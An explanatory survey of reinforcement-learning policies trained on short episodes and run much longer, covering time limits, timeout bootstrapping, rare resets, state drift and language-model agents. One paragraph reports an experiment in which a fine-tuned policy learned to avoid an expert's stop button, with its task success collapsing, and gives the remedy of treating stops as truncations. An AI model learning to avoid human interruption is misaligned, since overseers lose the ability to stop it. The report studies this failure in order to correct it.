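# Policies trained on short episodes and run for longer: evidence from reinforcement learning, robotics and driving, and what it means for language-model agents

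## Episodes, horizons and the three ways a longer run differs from training

Robots, driverless cars and programs that operate a computer have to choose one action after another, and engineers now often let them learn to do this instead of writing the rules by hand. In reinforcement learning, the system tries actions, receives a numerical reward and adjusts itself to collect more. In imitation learning, it learns to copy an expert's recorded actions. Either way, the system practices mostly in short runs and is then used for much longer than any of them. It can fail in the long run even if it did well in every practice run. Researchers in robotics and driving met this problem well before anyone gave language models tasks lasting hours.

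*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2018) trained simulated walking robots in runs of 300 time steps, or a little over two seconds of simulated time. It then tested them in runs of up to a million steps, or about two hours.

At each step the robot is in some state, which consists of the angles of its joints, how fast they are turning, and the height and tilt of its body. It takes an action, which here means a set of forces at the joints. The policy is the rule that picks the action from what the robot observes. Here it is a neural network, and training adjusts the network's numbers. After each action the simulator returns the next state and a reward, for instance for moving forward. An episode is one run from a starting state to an end. The simulator then resets the robot to a starting pose, with no trace of what happened before. The number of steps in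 a run is its horizon, so this robot has a training horizon of 300 and a deployment horizon of a million.

If the robot falls over, the task itself has ended the episode, which researchers call termination. If the simulator stops at step 300 while the robot is still walking, they call it truncation. The robot could have kept walking from the last state of a truncated run, as the Farama Foundation's *Handling Time Limits* explains in the documentation for Gymnasium, a library of training environments. A time limit that is part of the task, such as the end of a 300-step race, counts as termination. For such a task, the policy has to observe how much time remains, according to the Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API*.

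Training tries to raise the return, the sum of the rewards still to come. Researchers usually discount that sum: they multiply each later reward by one more factor of γ (gamma), the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. If r₁ is the next reward, r₂ the one after it and so on, then

return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

A discount factor γ below 1 keeps the sum finite even if the run never ends. If the robot earns a reward of 1 at every step and γ is 0.99, the sum over an endless run is 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, and a reward 300 steps away counts for only about 5% of its full weight. Many training methods also learn a value function, which estimates the return still to come from a given state.

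### Why practice runs are short

One reason to train a robot on short episodes, even if it will later walk for two hours, is that they can give it more varied experience. A budget of 300,000 simulated steps covers either one long walk, which will mostly repeat the same gait, or a thousand walks of 300 steps. Pardo and colleagues argue that starting from very different states helps to prevent training from settling on a policy that is good in only a small part of the state space. Resets help in this way only if the starting states vary. If every 300-step run starts from the same pose, the robot may never reach large parts of the state space, so they suggest randomising the starting states.

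Short runs also save computation. Early in training a policy is bad, and without a limit a robot could go round in circles indefinitely while the simulator kept computing. Runs with a known maximum length are also easier to process in batches. Outside simulators, long runs can be impractical to collect. *Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Myers, Ji and Eysenbach, 2025) names health care and robotic manipulation as areas where the need for long-horizon data rules out some uses of reinforcement learning.

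Another difficulty is credit assignment, the problem of working out which actions earned the return. A robot that falls at step 280 may have put its foot down badly at step 260, and the total reward does not show which of the 280 actions was at fault. In their simplest form, policy-gradient methods, a large family of training algorithms, make every action in a run more probable after a high return and less probable after a low one, and rely on the average over many runs to sort good actions from bad. That average gets noisier as runs get longer. *Agentic ESOpt* (2026) shows that, under its assumptions, the part of the variance that comes from the actions grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps. Better credit assignment would not remove the whole difficulty, since a longer task can also require a more complicated policy. *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (2025) argues that even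 with a perfect value function, the policy still has to fit the mapping from states to best actions, which for a distant goal can depend on the layout of the entire environment.

There are good reasons to keep training episodes short, and a policy trained on them can still work over a longer run. Pardo and colleagues trained a simulated one-legged robot in short episodes, and it then hopped for a million steps. Whether this works depends on which of three other things change along with the length.

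### What changes when the run gets longer

The first difference is the objective. If training treats step 300 as the end of the task, the return counts only the rewards before it. With the numbers above, this hardly matters at the start of an episode, where the sum over 300 steps is about 95 instead of the 100 it would be without a limit. With ten steps left, the sum is 9.6 instead of 100. Staying upright after step 300 adds nothing to this return, so a policy that maximises it may well sacrifice balance for a little extra distance. Pardo and colleagues saw their hopping robot dive forward just before the limit, which they call a "photo finish".

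If a changed objective were the only problem, the robot would fall right after step 300 in every run. It would fall from poses it had been in thousands of times, on an ordinary floor. More practice of the same kind would only make the dive more reliable. Changing the learning rule to account for the rewards the robot could have earned after the cutoff should fix the problem, even with the same 300-step episodes. The falls would be this predictable only if the policy has some information about how much time is left. Without it, training averages conflicting estimates for the same state, and the policy would probably be somewhat worse everywhere, without the falls clustering right after step 300.

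A longer run can also change which states the policy encounters. A slightly crooked step leaves the robot slightly tilted, the next step starts from that tilt, and after enough steps the robot may be leaning in a way that never occurred in training. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) describes this feedback for policies that copy an expert. One mistake can lead to observations quite unlike any in the expert's demonstrations, which cause further mistakes, and in the worst case the expected number of mistakes grows with the square of the run's length. Long runs also lead to new states without any mistake. A two-second episode won't include a worn joint, a low battery or a slope two hours' walk from the start unless someone deliberately starts the episode there.

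Suppose now that unfamiliar states were the only problem. The robot would walk well until its posture or speed left the range seen in training, and then it would fall. Elapsed time itself would not matter. A fresh robot started in the pose the first one had drifted into would fall within a few steps, and a robot returned to a familiar pose every 300 steps could keep walking indefinitely.

A theorem by Myers and colleagues supports treating length and unfamiliarity as separate. They consider policies that steer towards a goal using a learned distance that obeys the triangle inequality (going through a third place is never shorter than the direct route). If such a policy acts optimally whenever start and goal are less than some distance c apart, it also acts optimally at 2c, because a route of that length passes through a waypoint that the policy already handles. The same argument extends to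 4c, 8c and every distance beyond, so practice on short trips is enough for long ones. But the proof requires that the short trips cover the whole state space and that no states exist outside it, and the basic version also assumes an environment without randomness. These are strong conditions for a physical robot, and drift and wear undermine the one about coverage.

The last difference is that a longer run is more likely to include rare events. Say that a gust strong enough to topple an unprepared robot comes at random, once in 100,000 steps on average. A 300-step episode then has a 0.3% chance of containing one, so the policy gets about one gust to learn from in every 333 episodes. A million-step run will contain about ten. Liu and Feng (2022) explain in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* that when the events that matter are this rare, most of the data carries almost no information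 about them, and the amount of data needed to learn about them rises steeply as they get rarer.

If rare events were the only problem, and the robot fell at every gust, its failures would follow the simplest model in reliability engineering. *Exponential*, a handbook page from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives the formulas. The hazard rate, which is the chance of failing in the next unit of time given no failure so far, is a constant λ. The chance of having failed by time t is 1 − e^(−λt), and the mean time to failure is 1/λ. With λ at one in 100,000 steps, the robot would be no more likely to fall in its second hour than in its first. It would still almost certainly fall somewhere in a million steps because there are so many of them (the chance of getting through is about 1 in 22,000). Splitting the million steps into 3,333 separate short runs would help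 distinguish these failures from slow drift. The expected number of gusts, and therefore of falls, would stay at ten, whereas frequent resets would prevent most of the falls caused by drift.

A constant hazard rate does not prove that rare outside events caused the failures, because a policy that stumbles at random once in 100,000 steps and cannot recover produces the same curve. A single fall can also have several causes. A gust is a rare event that throws the robot into an unfamiliar pose, and a policy trained on a return that stops at step 300 may already be walking closer to losing its balance. Records of long runs will often fit more than one explanation. Experiments that change one thing at a time, such as the starting pose, the learning rule or the frequency of gusts, are much better at telling the explanations apart.

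### Language-model agents

A language-model agent is a language model that acts over many turns by calling tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and reading the results. Software around the model runs the loop, executes the tool calls, stores notes and retries after errors. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, calls this software the harness and treats it as separate from the agent. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) counts both the language model and the scaffold (another word for the harness) as the policy, and the tools as part of the environment. Including the harness in the policy is probably more useful for long runs, because the harness controls how much of the past the model can read.

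The terms used for the walking robot also apply to language-model agents, with some adjustment. In *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), the state includes the conversation so far, any text the agent has retrieved and the condition of the outside environment, which the agent sees only in part. An action is the model's complete response at one turn. The reward typically comes once, at the end, when the task has succeeded or failed. Zhang puts typical runs at 10 to more than 100 turns, and cites one software-engineering set-up where agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes. Long runs with a single final reward make credit assignment harder. If a run fails because of one wrong tool call at turn 3, simple methods penalise dozens of correct later actions just as heavily.

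Unlike the robot's run, a language-model agent's run is hard to lengthen without also changing the states it encounters. A steady gait is a cycle, so the robot's state at step 200,000 can be nearly identical to its state at step 200. An agent's policy acts on its history, which *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) defines as the full sequence of observations, actions and rewards up to that point. This history grows at every turn, so it never repeats. An agent trained on runs of at most 100 turns therefore gets an unfamiliar kind of input at turn 300, even if it has made no mistakes, unless the harness shortens the history. The shortened history may also be unlike anything in training.

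Chen and colleagues distinguish between "long-horizon", "long-context" and "long-term memory", which people often use interchangeably. A task has a long horizon if it requires many decisions or actions. A model has a long context if it can take in many tokens at once. A system as a whole has long-term memory if information from one step or session is still available at a later one.

Any of these can occur without the others. A harness that keeps summarising and discarding old material can take a model with a short context through a task of many steps, at some risk of throwing away a detail that turns out to matter. A model can write a very long answer to a single question, as DeepSeek-R1 did on competition mathematics with about 23,000 tokens on average by Zhang's figures, and the task still takes only one turn. A chatbot that stores a user's preferences has lasting memory and may never face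 a long task. ("Time horizon" has yet another meaning in work on AI capabilities: the length of task, measured by how long a person would need, that a system completes at a fixed success rate.)

The distinction helps diagnose why an agent fails late in a long task. If the task's full history still fits in the agent's context, Chen and colleagues would look first at how well the model uses a long input. If the history has outgrown the context, the more likely cause is information that the harness lost. If memory carries over from earlier tasks, stale or conflicting notes can cause the failure.

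Lasting memory also makes resets incomplete. When the simulator returns the walking robot to its starting pose, nothing from the last episode remains, but an agent with lasting memory starts its fiftieth task with notes from the previous forty-nine. If every training episode began with an empty memory, the agent never practised starting with such notes, and the run to compare with a training episode may be the whole series of tasks, even if each task is short.

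## How time limits in training change what an agent learns

An engineer may stop every training episode at step T because the task really ends there, or the task may continue past a limit set only for training. These cases need different learning rules. Pardo and colleagues point out that common implementations treated every timeout as a real ending and gave the policy no information about the time left, a combination that is wrong in both cases.

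*Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference with a racing car that has to complete a set number of laps. If the race ends at the finish line, it doesn't matter that the car would crash just past it, because the car never gets there. If the car has to keep driving, the policy should go a little slower on the last lap to stay on the road.

### Two returns and two update targets

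If the task ends at step T, the return from step t stops there too:

return = rₜ₊₁ + γrₜ₊₂ + … + γ^(T−t−1)·r_T

This sum is finite even with γ = 1. It also depends on how many steps are left, so the value function, like the policy, needs the remaining time as an input. Pardo and colleagues write the value as v(s, T − t), the expected return from state s with T − t steps left. They call a learner with this input time-aware.

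If the task continues after step T, the return is the infinite discounted sum of rewards and does not depend on the time left in the training episode. Training never observes the rewards after the cutoff, but the value function can estimate them. Many algorithms learn that function one step at a time. After the robot moves from state s to state s′ and receives a reward r, they shift the estimate for s towards a target, normally r + γv(s′). Researchers call this bootstrapping because the target uses an estimate for the next state in place of rewards not yet observed.

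The two cases differ in when the algorithm should leave out the second term:

- If the task ends at T, the target is r at every ending, including the timeout. At all other steps it is r + γv(s′, T − t − 1).
- If the task goes on, the target is r only where the task itself ended the episode, for instance through a fall. At all other steps, including a timeout, it is r + γv(s′).

Pardo and colleagues call the second rule partial-episode bootstrapping.

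The robot in the earlier example earns a reward of 1 at every step, and with γ at 0.99 the true value is 100. If a training episode has 50 steps left and the algorithm treats the timeout as a real ending, the return is (1 − 0.99⁵⁰)/(1 − 0.99), or about 39.5. The rewards after the cutoff are worth 100 at the cutoff, and discounting them over 50 steps gives 0.99⁵⁰ × 100, or about 60.5. Bootstrapping adds back exactly this amount if the value estimate at the cutoff is right.

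A learner that treats timeouts as endings and can't observe the remaining time gets contradictory targets for similar states. A robot in a steady gait repeats much the same poses throughout an episode of T steps. If it earns a reward of 1 per step, the target for its value estimate v is 1 on the step where the episode times out and 1 + γv on all the others. The estimate settles at a compromise, v = 1/(1 − γ(1 − 1/T)). With γ = 0.99, that is about 91 for T = 1,000, 75 for T = 300 and 34 for T = 50, compared with 100 if timeouts were not treated as endings. Pardo and colleagues saw similar averaging in a pole-balancing task with a limit of 1,000 steps. With the remaining time as an input, the estimated value declined towards the deadline, as it should. Without it, the estimate slowly approached a constant.

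The compromise also shifts during training, because the policy affects which states the timeouts occur in. If the policy keeps the robot in its starting state for the whole episode, one in every T visits to that state ends in a timeout, but if the policy always leaves immediately, none do. For a learner without a clock, the environment therefore appears to change whenever the policy does.

### Two problems small enough to work by hand

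Pardo and colleagues built the Last Moment problem to show that some tasks are impossible without a clock. It has two states, A and B, and every episode starts in A. Staying in A gives a reward of 0. Jumping to B gives a reward of 1, but the agent cannot leave B, and every further step there gives a reward of -1.

Suppose the episode lasts ten steps. The best plan is to stay for nine steps and jump on the tenth, for a return of 1. Jumping on the first step gives 1 − 9 = −8. Without a clock, A looks the same at every step, so a policy with a fixed choice for each state either jumps at once or never jumps. Jumping at random doesn't help, because a jump on step 8, which loses a point overall, is always more likely than a jump on step 10, which gains one. The best policy without a clock is therefore to stay in A forever and earn nothing.

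Their two-goal gridworld shows a less obvious problem, in which the lack of a clock harms training even though the finished policy would not need one. One corner of the grid is worth 50 points and the opposite corner 20. The agent loses 1 point for each move and none for staying put. Each episode starts in a random cell and ends at a goal or after three steps. If those three steps are the whole task, the best policy is to head for the nearest goal when it is within reach and otherwise to stay put.

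The learner uses tabular Q-learning, which keeps a table of the estimated return for each action in each cell. Next to the 50-point goal, the last move costs 1 and earns 50, so the estimate is 49, whichever step of the episode it is. For a cell one move further out, two-thirds of the updates happen with time remaining, and these include the discounted 49. The other third happen on the last step and include nothing but the cost of the move. The estimate is therefore

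−1 + ⅔ × 0.99 × 49 ≈ 31.3

The same calculation gives about 19.7 for a cell three moves from the goal and 12.0 for a cell four moves away. But the agent has only three steps, so it can't reach the goal from four moves away. If the other goal is also out of reach, the more distant cell should have a value of 0, and the right action is to stay there. It has a positive value because the updates ignored how many steps were left. According to Pardo and colleagues, the resulting policy always heads for the nearest goal, even when there is no time to get there.

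A learner with a separate table for each time step avoids the leak and finds the best three-step policy. Now suppose the three-step limit exists only in training and the task continues past it. With bootstrapping at the timeouts, the estimates for the 50-point goal fall off much more slowly: 49, 47.5, 46.0, 44.6. The policy then always heads for that goal, even from cells more than three steps away. The learner with neither correction fails here too, because its estimates fall off too fast.

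Monte Carlo methods learn only from complete observed returns, without bootstrapping. They avoid the leak in the gridworld because no observed return includes a goal that was out of reach. They still can't solve the Last Moment problem without a clock.

### Policies that observe the remaining time

For larger tests, Pardo and colleagues used PPO (proximal policy optimization), an algorithm that alternates between running the current policy and updating it on the data just collected. They trained PPO on 19 standard control tasks, mostly simulated bodies that have to walk, run or balance, with and without the remaining time as an extra input, given as a single number. The time limit was 1,000 steps in every task but one, which had a limit of 50.

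Adding a clock to the agent's input significantly improved results on several of the tasks. With γ at 0.99, agents with and without the clock often performed about equally at first, but those without it then stopped improving, for instance on a two-legged walker and a humanoid. The proposed explanation is that the robots fell less as they improved, so more episodes ended in a timeout and more of the training targets conflicted. With γ at 1, agents without the clock often got drastically worse. The conflict is larger in this case because the return from the same pose can be close to 1,000 near the start of an episode and 1 at the end.

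In Queue of Cars, a task designed for the study, a driver stuck behind slow traffic has to reach an exit nine places ahead before time runs out. Staying in the queue has a 50% chance of moving the car forward. Overtaking has an 80% chance but carries a 10% risk of a collision. The right amount of risk depends on both the distance and the time left, and PPO learned to adjust to both when it received the time left as an input. Without that input, it learned a fixed mixture of safe and dangerous moves for each position, and the mixture varied with the random seed.

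The hopping robot that dives at the deadline was also time-aware and was trained with a limit of 300 steps. Without time as an input, PPO did not learn to dive. When the discount factor γ was 1, it sometimes learned to stand still and collect the bonus for staying upright.

The dive suits a 300-step race, but adding a clock is the wrong correction if the limit exists only in training. It may do more harm than leaving the error uncorrected, because the policy can then learn exactly when future rewards stop counting. Past step 300, the clock would also show values the policy never saw in training.

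### Policies trained to continue past the cutoff

Pardo and colleagues used their million-step runs to test bootstrapping at timeouts. They trained the hopper and the walker with bootstrapping on 300-step episodes, and with ordinary PPO on 300-step and 1,000-step episodes. The policies trained with bootstrapping did significantly better on both robots.

The learning curves are weaker evidence about endurance than the million-step limit suggests, because they show the discounted return. With γ at 0.99, a reward 500 steps away counts for less than 1% of its full weight, so a robot that hops for 1,000 steps scores almost the same as one that hops for a million. The hopper that did keep going for a million steps is better evidence, since it had trained with bootstrapping on episodes of only 200 steps.

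Another task had no natural end. A ball has to push a cube to a target, and as soon as the cube arrives, the target moves to a new random place. The only reward is 1 point for each target reached. Training episodes lasted 50 steps, usually enough for one target, and test episodes lasted 1,000. PPO with bootstrapping reached far more targets than PPO without it. This is a harder test than hopping in one respect, because the policy has to continue from wherever the last push left the ball and the cube. Without bootstrapping, PPO gives no credit for leaving them in a good position if the episode is about to end.

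Mishandled timeouts also interfere with experience replay, which stores past transitions (state, action, reward, next state) in a buffer and trains on random samples from it. Zhang and Sutton (2017), in *A Deeper Look at Experience Replay*, reported that a large buffer can significantly hurt learning. Pardo and colleagues repeated one of their experiments, a gridworld with a limit of 200 steps, and also found that performance deteriorated quickly as the buffer grew. When they bootstrapped at timeouts, learning was much faster and buffer size made almost no difference. They argue that the pattern of timeouts depends on the policy's current behavior, so stored timeouts become misleading once the policy changes.

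Zhang and Sutton revised their own experiments after that result and still found that large buffers can impair learning. They bootstrapped at timeouts and raised the limit in their gridworld to 5,000 steps, so that episodes rarely reached it. With a table of values, the agent still learned fastest with the smallest buffer, of 100 transitions. With a small neural network, it failed to find the best route when the buffer held 100,000 transitions or more. Their explanation is that a rare and important experience can take a long time to have any effect when the buffer is large, regardless of time limits. If the algorithm samples one transition per step from a full buffer of size m, the chance that it uses a new transition within k steps is 1 − (1 − 1/m)^k. For 100 steps, that is 63% with a buffer of 100 and 0.1% with a buffer of 100,000. Mishandled timeouts probably account for most of the damage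 in the experiment that Pardo and colleagues repeated, but large buffers can also impair learning on their own.

### How much harm the error does

When an algorithm treats a timeout as an ending, it leaves out a share of the value equal to γ raised to the number of steps left. With γ at 0.99, this share is above 5% only in the last 298 steps, which is almost all of a 300-step episode but under a third of a 1,000-step one. With γ at 0.97, it is above 5% only in the last 98 steps.

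An error of the same size in every state would do little harm, because a policy improves by comparing options. Pardo and colleagues list other reasons why policies without a clock often perform quite well. The limit may be so long that episodes rarely reach it. The observations may contain hints about the time, such as the distance covered. Or the robot may seldom be in the same state at two different times, so few targets conflict.

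Experiments with a 1,000-step limit have given conflicting results on how much the correction matters. In *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?*, Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues (2020) trained more than 250,000 policies on five simulated locomotion tasks while varying over 50 details of the algorithm. The correction made no visible difference, and they advise that long limits don't need it. In *Learning to Locomote*, Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020) found that it improved results significantly at the same limit, most of all for the four-legged "ant" and the "half-cheetah", which reach the limit most readily. Their study used a different simulator and TD3, an algorithm that trains from a replay buffer, so the buffer might explain the discrepancy.

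That can't be the whole explanation, however. *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues, 2021) used PPO without a replay buffer, and its 20-second episodes also lasted 1,000 steps. Bootstrapping at timeouts raised the total reward of the four-legged robots by roughly 10–20% and made the value estimates more accurate, although the robots could learn to walk without it. The error can therefore still matter with a limit of 1,000 steps, and since the correction takes about one line of code, there is little reason to leave it out.

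The damage can be much worse if the policy has some influence over when the cutoff comes. No policy can learn to avoid a timeout that arrives at step 300 whatever the robot does, but it can learn to avoid a stop button that a human presses in response to the robot's behaviour. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) reports experiments that fine-tuned a policy while an expert could stop the run. In one of them, the algorithm recorded each stop as a termination. The fine-tuning reward was zero throughout, so nothing explicitly penalised a stop, yet the policy learned to avoid being stopped and its success rate at the task collapsed. This happened because a termination sets all later value to zero, and losing that value outweighed everything else in the objective. The remedy was to record the stop as a truncation and bootstrap from the next state. Pardo and colleagues had already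 noted that their method applies to any early ending that isn't part of the task.

### When the estimate at the cutoff is wrong

Bootstrapping replaces unobserved rewards with an estimate, which can be wrong. Suppose the value function estimates the robot's value at the cutoff as 160 when the true value is 100. The target return for the state 50 steps earlier is then too high by 0.99⁵⁰ × 60, or about 36. For states just before the cutoff, it is too high by almost the full 60.

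For the hopper this is a minor problem, because its pose at step 300 closely resembles its pose at step 150, and the training data include many examples of what happens after step 150. The problem would be worse for a robot that always starts at one end of a long platform and would reach the edge after 400 steps. In 300-step episodes it would never fall off. The estimate at step 300 would be extrapolated from earlier stretches of the platform, where walking forward was always safe, so bootstrapping would reinforce walking towards the edge. More such episodes would not correct the estimate, because none of them would continue past step 300.

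Pardo and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs reliable predictions, which is another reason to use the random starting states they recommend. If some episodes began near the edge of the platform, the value function would learn about the fall, and bootstrapping would carry that information back to states farther from the edge.

There is some evidence of this weakness in robotic manipulation. *Offline Policy Evaluation for Manipulation Policies via Discounted Liveness Formulation* (2026) uses recorded episodes to judge how well a policy works. Many of the recordings timed out before the robot had either succeeded or failed. A pessimistic default would count them as failures, which underrates policies that make a mistake and then recover, since recovery takes time. The method instead bootstraps, giving a state in a timed-out episode a better value if it leads to a state already seen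 in a successful one. Of the methods compared, it consistently had the best score for successes and the worst for failures, and the paper attributes both to the bootstrapping. If missing a failure is worse than missing a success, the pessimistic default may be the better choice.

### Changes in software and in robot training

For years, OpenAI's Gym, the most widely used interface for training environments, made it easy to mishandle time limits. Each step returned a single flag, "done", that meant only that the environment needed a reset. A separate field recorded whether a time limit was the cause, but many programmers didn't know about it. In July 2022, the Farama Foundation, which maintains Gym's successor Gymnasium, checked the top four search results for tutorials on DQN (a common deep-learning version of Q-learning) and found that only one handled timeouts correctly.

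Version 0.26 of Gym replaced "done" with two flags, "terminated" and "truncated". The Farama Foundation gives the incorrect and the correct version of the target in its documentation, and they differ in one word:

incorrect: target = reward + γ × (1 − done) × value of next state

correct: target = reward + γ × (1 − terminated) × value of next state

The developers considered less disruptive designs, such as a "done" flag that carried the extra information, but rejected them because old programs would have kept running without errors while making the same mistake. The new interface breaks old programs, so their owners have to look at the problem. The interface still can't determine whether a deadline is part of the task. For tasks where it is, Gymnasium includes an optional component that adds the current time step to the observations.

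In robot locomotion, Rudin and colleagues needed the correction because their value function could learn to predict a fall from the robot's posture but could not predict a timeout, since the observations did not include the time. Some earlier programs had avoided the problem by assuming that a timeout could occur only on the last step of a batch of data. That assumption did not hold for Rudin and colleagues, who simulated thousands of robots in parallel and updated the policy after every few dozen steps, so one episode stretched over many batches. They changed the Gym interface to detect timeouts and added the estimated future value to the last reward.

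This is now standard in the software that grew out of their work. *RSL-RL* (Schwarke, Mittal and colleagues, 2025) describes a library that handles timeouts properly in its version of PPO and works with several of the main robot simulators, including NVIDIA's Isaac Lab.

Algorithms that reuse old data need more care. Sabatini, Li and Hutter (2026), in *Bridging the Gap*, adapted one of them, SAC (soft actor-critic), to the same kind of massively parallel simulation. These simulators reset a robot immediately after a timeout, so the "next state" they return is the starting pose of a new episode. Bootstrapping from that pose would use the value of a fresh start instead of the value of the state where the robot stopped. Even a correct value would become outdated if it were calculated once and stored, because the value function and the policy keep changing while the record sits in the buffer.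 Sabatini and colleagues therefore store the last state before the reset and recalculate its value each time the algorithm uses the record.

With this and several other changes, SAC matched PPO on seven legged robots over rough terrain. The other changes affected the range of actions, the initial exploration and the number of steps over which rewards accumulate, so the result doesn't show how much the timeouts contributed.

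*rl-triton* (2026), a library of fast routines for these calculations, has to distinguish another kind of boundary. The data for one update often stops mid-episode because the batch is full. The algorithm has to bootstrap there, as it does at a timeout, but the robot continues from the same state in the next batch, with no reset.

Even with correct targets, the data may not cover the whole episode. If thousands of simulated robots all start at the same moment and the algorithm updates the policy every few steps, each update uses data from only one stage of the episode. *Staggered Environment Resets Improve Massively Parallel On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that training then repeatedly oversamples the early part. Resetting the robots at different times gave broad and stable coverage without changing the learning algorithm. On a block-stacking task, policies trained on short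 batches with staggered resets reached their final performance two to three times faster than policies trained on long batches. RSL-RL has a similar option that ends some of the first episodes early at random, so that the robots are at different stages.

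## States that short episodes never reach

A robot trained with the right targets at every timeout can still fall at step 5,000 if its training never included a similar situation. The policy may perform very well in states within one episode's length of its starting poses and badly outside them.

Researchers have tried to fix this by resetting the robot less often, so that it practises wherever its own actions lead, but learning usually got much worse.

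### Learning with few resets or none

Resets take almost no effort in a simulator, but a real robot learning to close a door needs someone to open it again after every attempt. In *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning*, Sharma, Xu and colleagues (2021) measured how well existing algorithms learn when such help is rare. Standard training resets the environment every 100 to 1,000 steps, or every few seconds to few minutes of operation. They consider it more realistic to reset every 100,000 to 1,000,000 steps, or every few hours to few days.

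Sharma and colleagues first used SAC to train two simulated animals, a cheetah that runs and a fish that swims to a target, and varied the interval between resets from 1,000 to 200,000 steps. The test runs always lasted 1,000 steps. Performance fell drastically as resets became rarer, even for the cheetah, which runs on an endless plane and can improve its gait anywhere. They attribute the drop to the value estimates. Each estimate bootstraps on the next one, and without resets that chain can be 100,000 steps long, which makes learning unstable. They shortened the chain by treating every 1,000th step as the end of an episode. Although this gives the wrong target for a task that continues, it effectively solved the problem for the cheetah. It did not help the fish, which has to leave its target before it can practise reaching it again.

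Sharma and colleagues' benchmark, EARL, has six simulated tasks: moving a mug to marked places on a table, closing a door, inserting a peg, operating kitchen appliances, picking up a light bulb with a four-fingered hand, and walking to targets inside a pen. The environment resets every 100,000 to 400,000 steps. They compared ordinary reinforcement learning with three methods designed for rare resets. FBRL trains a second policy that returns the robot to its starting states, R3L trains one that pushes it into new states, and VaPRL gives the robot a curriculum of starting points to practise from. They also trained a learner that was reset about a thousand times as often. In the three tasks below, the maximum score is 1.

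| Training method | Mug | Door | Peg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learning, rare resets | 0.32 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| FBRL, rare resets | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| R3L, rare resets | 0.96 | 0.54 | 0.00 |
| VaPRL, rare resets | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.02 |
| Ordinary learning, frequent resets | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The states visited suggest why the peg task was so hard. Frequent resets kept the learner close to the starting states and the goal. Without frequent resets, the peg got stuck around the goal box, the gripper in the mug task drifted towards the corners of the table, and the walking robot wandered away from its targets.

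Resets therefore help by narrowing the range of states a policy meets in training, but this narrows the range from which it works well. In the mug task, Sharma and colleagues also tested the trained policies from starting states spread evenly across the whole range. The policy trained with frequent resets lost 37.4% of its performance, compared with 14.3% for FBRL and 2% for VaPRL. This is only one task, and the methods for rare resets could already solve it, but it is direct evidence that a policy can do well from its usual starting states and much worse from others it could meet.

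### Traps and drift

Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*, trained policies without resets. They chose five tasks in which the robot can always recover from a bad state, because no algorithm can learn much from a robot that has fallen and cannot get up. In three of the five tasks, none of the four algorithms tested learned a reasonable policy in most runs. They then added resets at random, with a probability of 1%, 0.1% or 0.01% at each step.

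These occasional resets made SAC's margin over a random policy about 15 times as large on Swimmer, a snake-like robot. The gain for PPO on the same robot was only 9%. Wan and colleagues report the best of three reset rates, which slightly overstates the benefit of resets but can hardly explain a factor of 15. Resets made little difference in the other two tasks, reaching for a target and pushing an object. The target or object already jumped to a random place every 50 or 100 steps, which may have served as a partial reset.

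The robots failed in two ways. A humanoid that had to stand up stayed for long periods in a small set of low postures. It was physically able to leave them but explored too little to discover how, and a reset got it out. Swimmer instead kept moving into new states, and the angle of its front segment drifted from 0 to about −50 radians over the first million steps.

Fifty radians is about eight full turns, and after each full turn the segment points in the same direction as before. But the network received the raw angle, so every turn produced inputs outside the range it had seen. Wan and colleagues repeated the experiment with the angle converted to the range from −π to π, with the same physics and still no resets. Performance improved by 1,608% for DDPG, 347% for TD3 and 1,027% for SAC, all of which train from a replay buffer. This is unusually clear evidence because only the representation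 of the angle changed. Most drift is harder to fix, since a worn joint, for example, behaves differently from a new one.

Swimmer's good scores with resets come from runs in which the resets continued, so they don't show that the policy would keep swimming once the resets stopped. There is good reason to doubt that it would, because the policy takes the raw angle as input.

### Large values and cheap falls

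Tasks without an end also make the value function harder to learn, even in familiar states. If a policy earns an average reward of r̄ per step, the value of a state is

v(s) = r̄/(1 − γ) + (a part that depends on s)

Only the second part helps to choose between actions. With r̄ = 1, the first part is 100 at γ = 0.99 and 1,000 at γ = 0.999, and a small percentage error in fitting such a large constant can hide the differences between states. When Wan and colleagues raised γ from 0.99 to 0.999, most results got worse, even though a long run would seem to need a γ close to 1. Adding 100 to every reward, which doesn't change which policy is best in an endless task, led to catastrophic failure in almost every case.

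A technique called reward centering reduces the problem. The algorithm keeps a running estimate R̄ of the average reward and subtracts it from each reward, so that it corrects the value of s in proportion to

δ = r − R̄ + γv(s′) − v(s)

This improved or maintained the performance of every algorithm Wan and colleagues tried, and it removed the harm from the added constant. A γ of 0.999 still gave worse results than 0.99, but the gap was much smaller.

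Another set of their experiments still reset the robot after a fall but counted the rewards that came afterward, so a fall incurred a fixed penalty instead of ending the rewards. With a penalty of 10, a humanoid trained this way with SAC earned 8.0 points per step and fell about 164 times in 10,000 steps. The same algorithm trained on ordinary episodes earned 6.2 points and fell 1.4 times. The robot trained through resets had learned that falling lost it little reward. In a separate comparison, raising the penalty from 1 to 100 cut the falls from 215 to about 2 and barely changed the reward apart from penalties. Anyone training a robot this way therefore has to base the penalty on how harmful a real fall would be, and setting it high may sacrifice little other reward.

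### Memory that outlasts its training

Many policies need a memory because the current observation leaves out something they saw earlier. A recurrent network's memory is its hidden state, a list of numbers that it updates at every step from the old list and the new observation. Its action depends on both the hidden state and the observation. A robot can therefore be in a familiar pose on a familiar floor and still be in a state it never trained on, because its hidden state has drifted.

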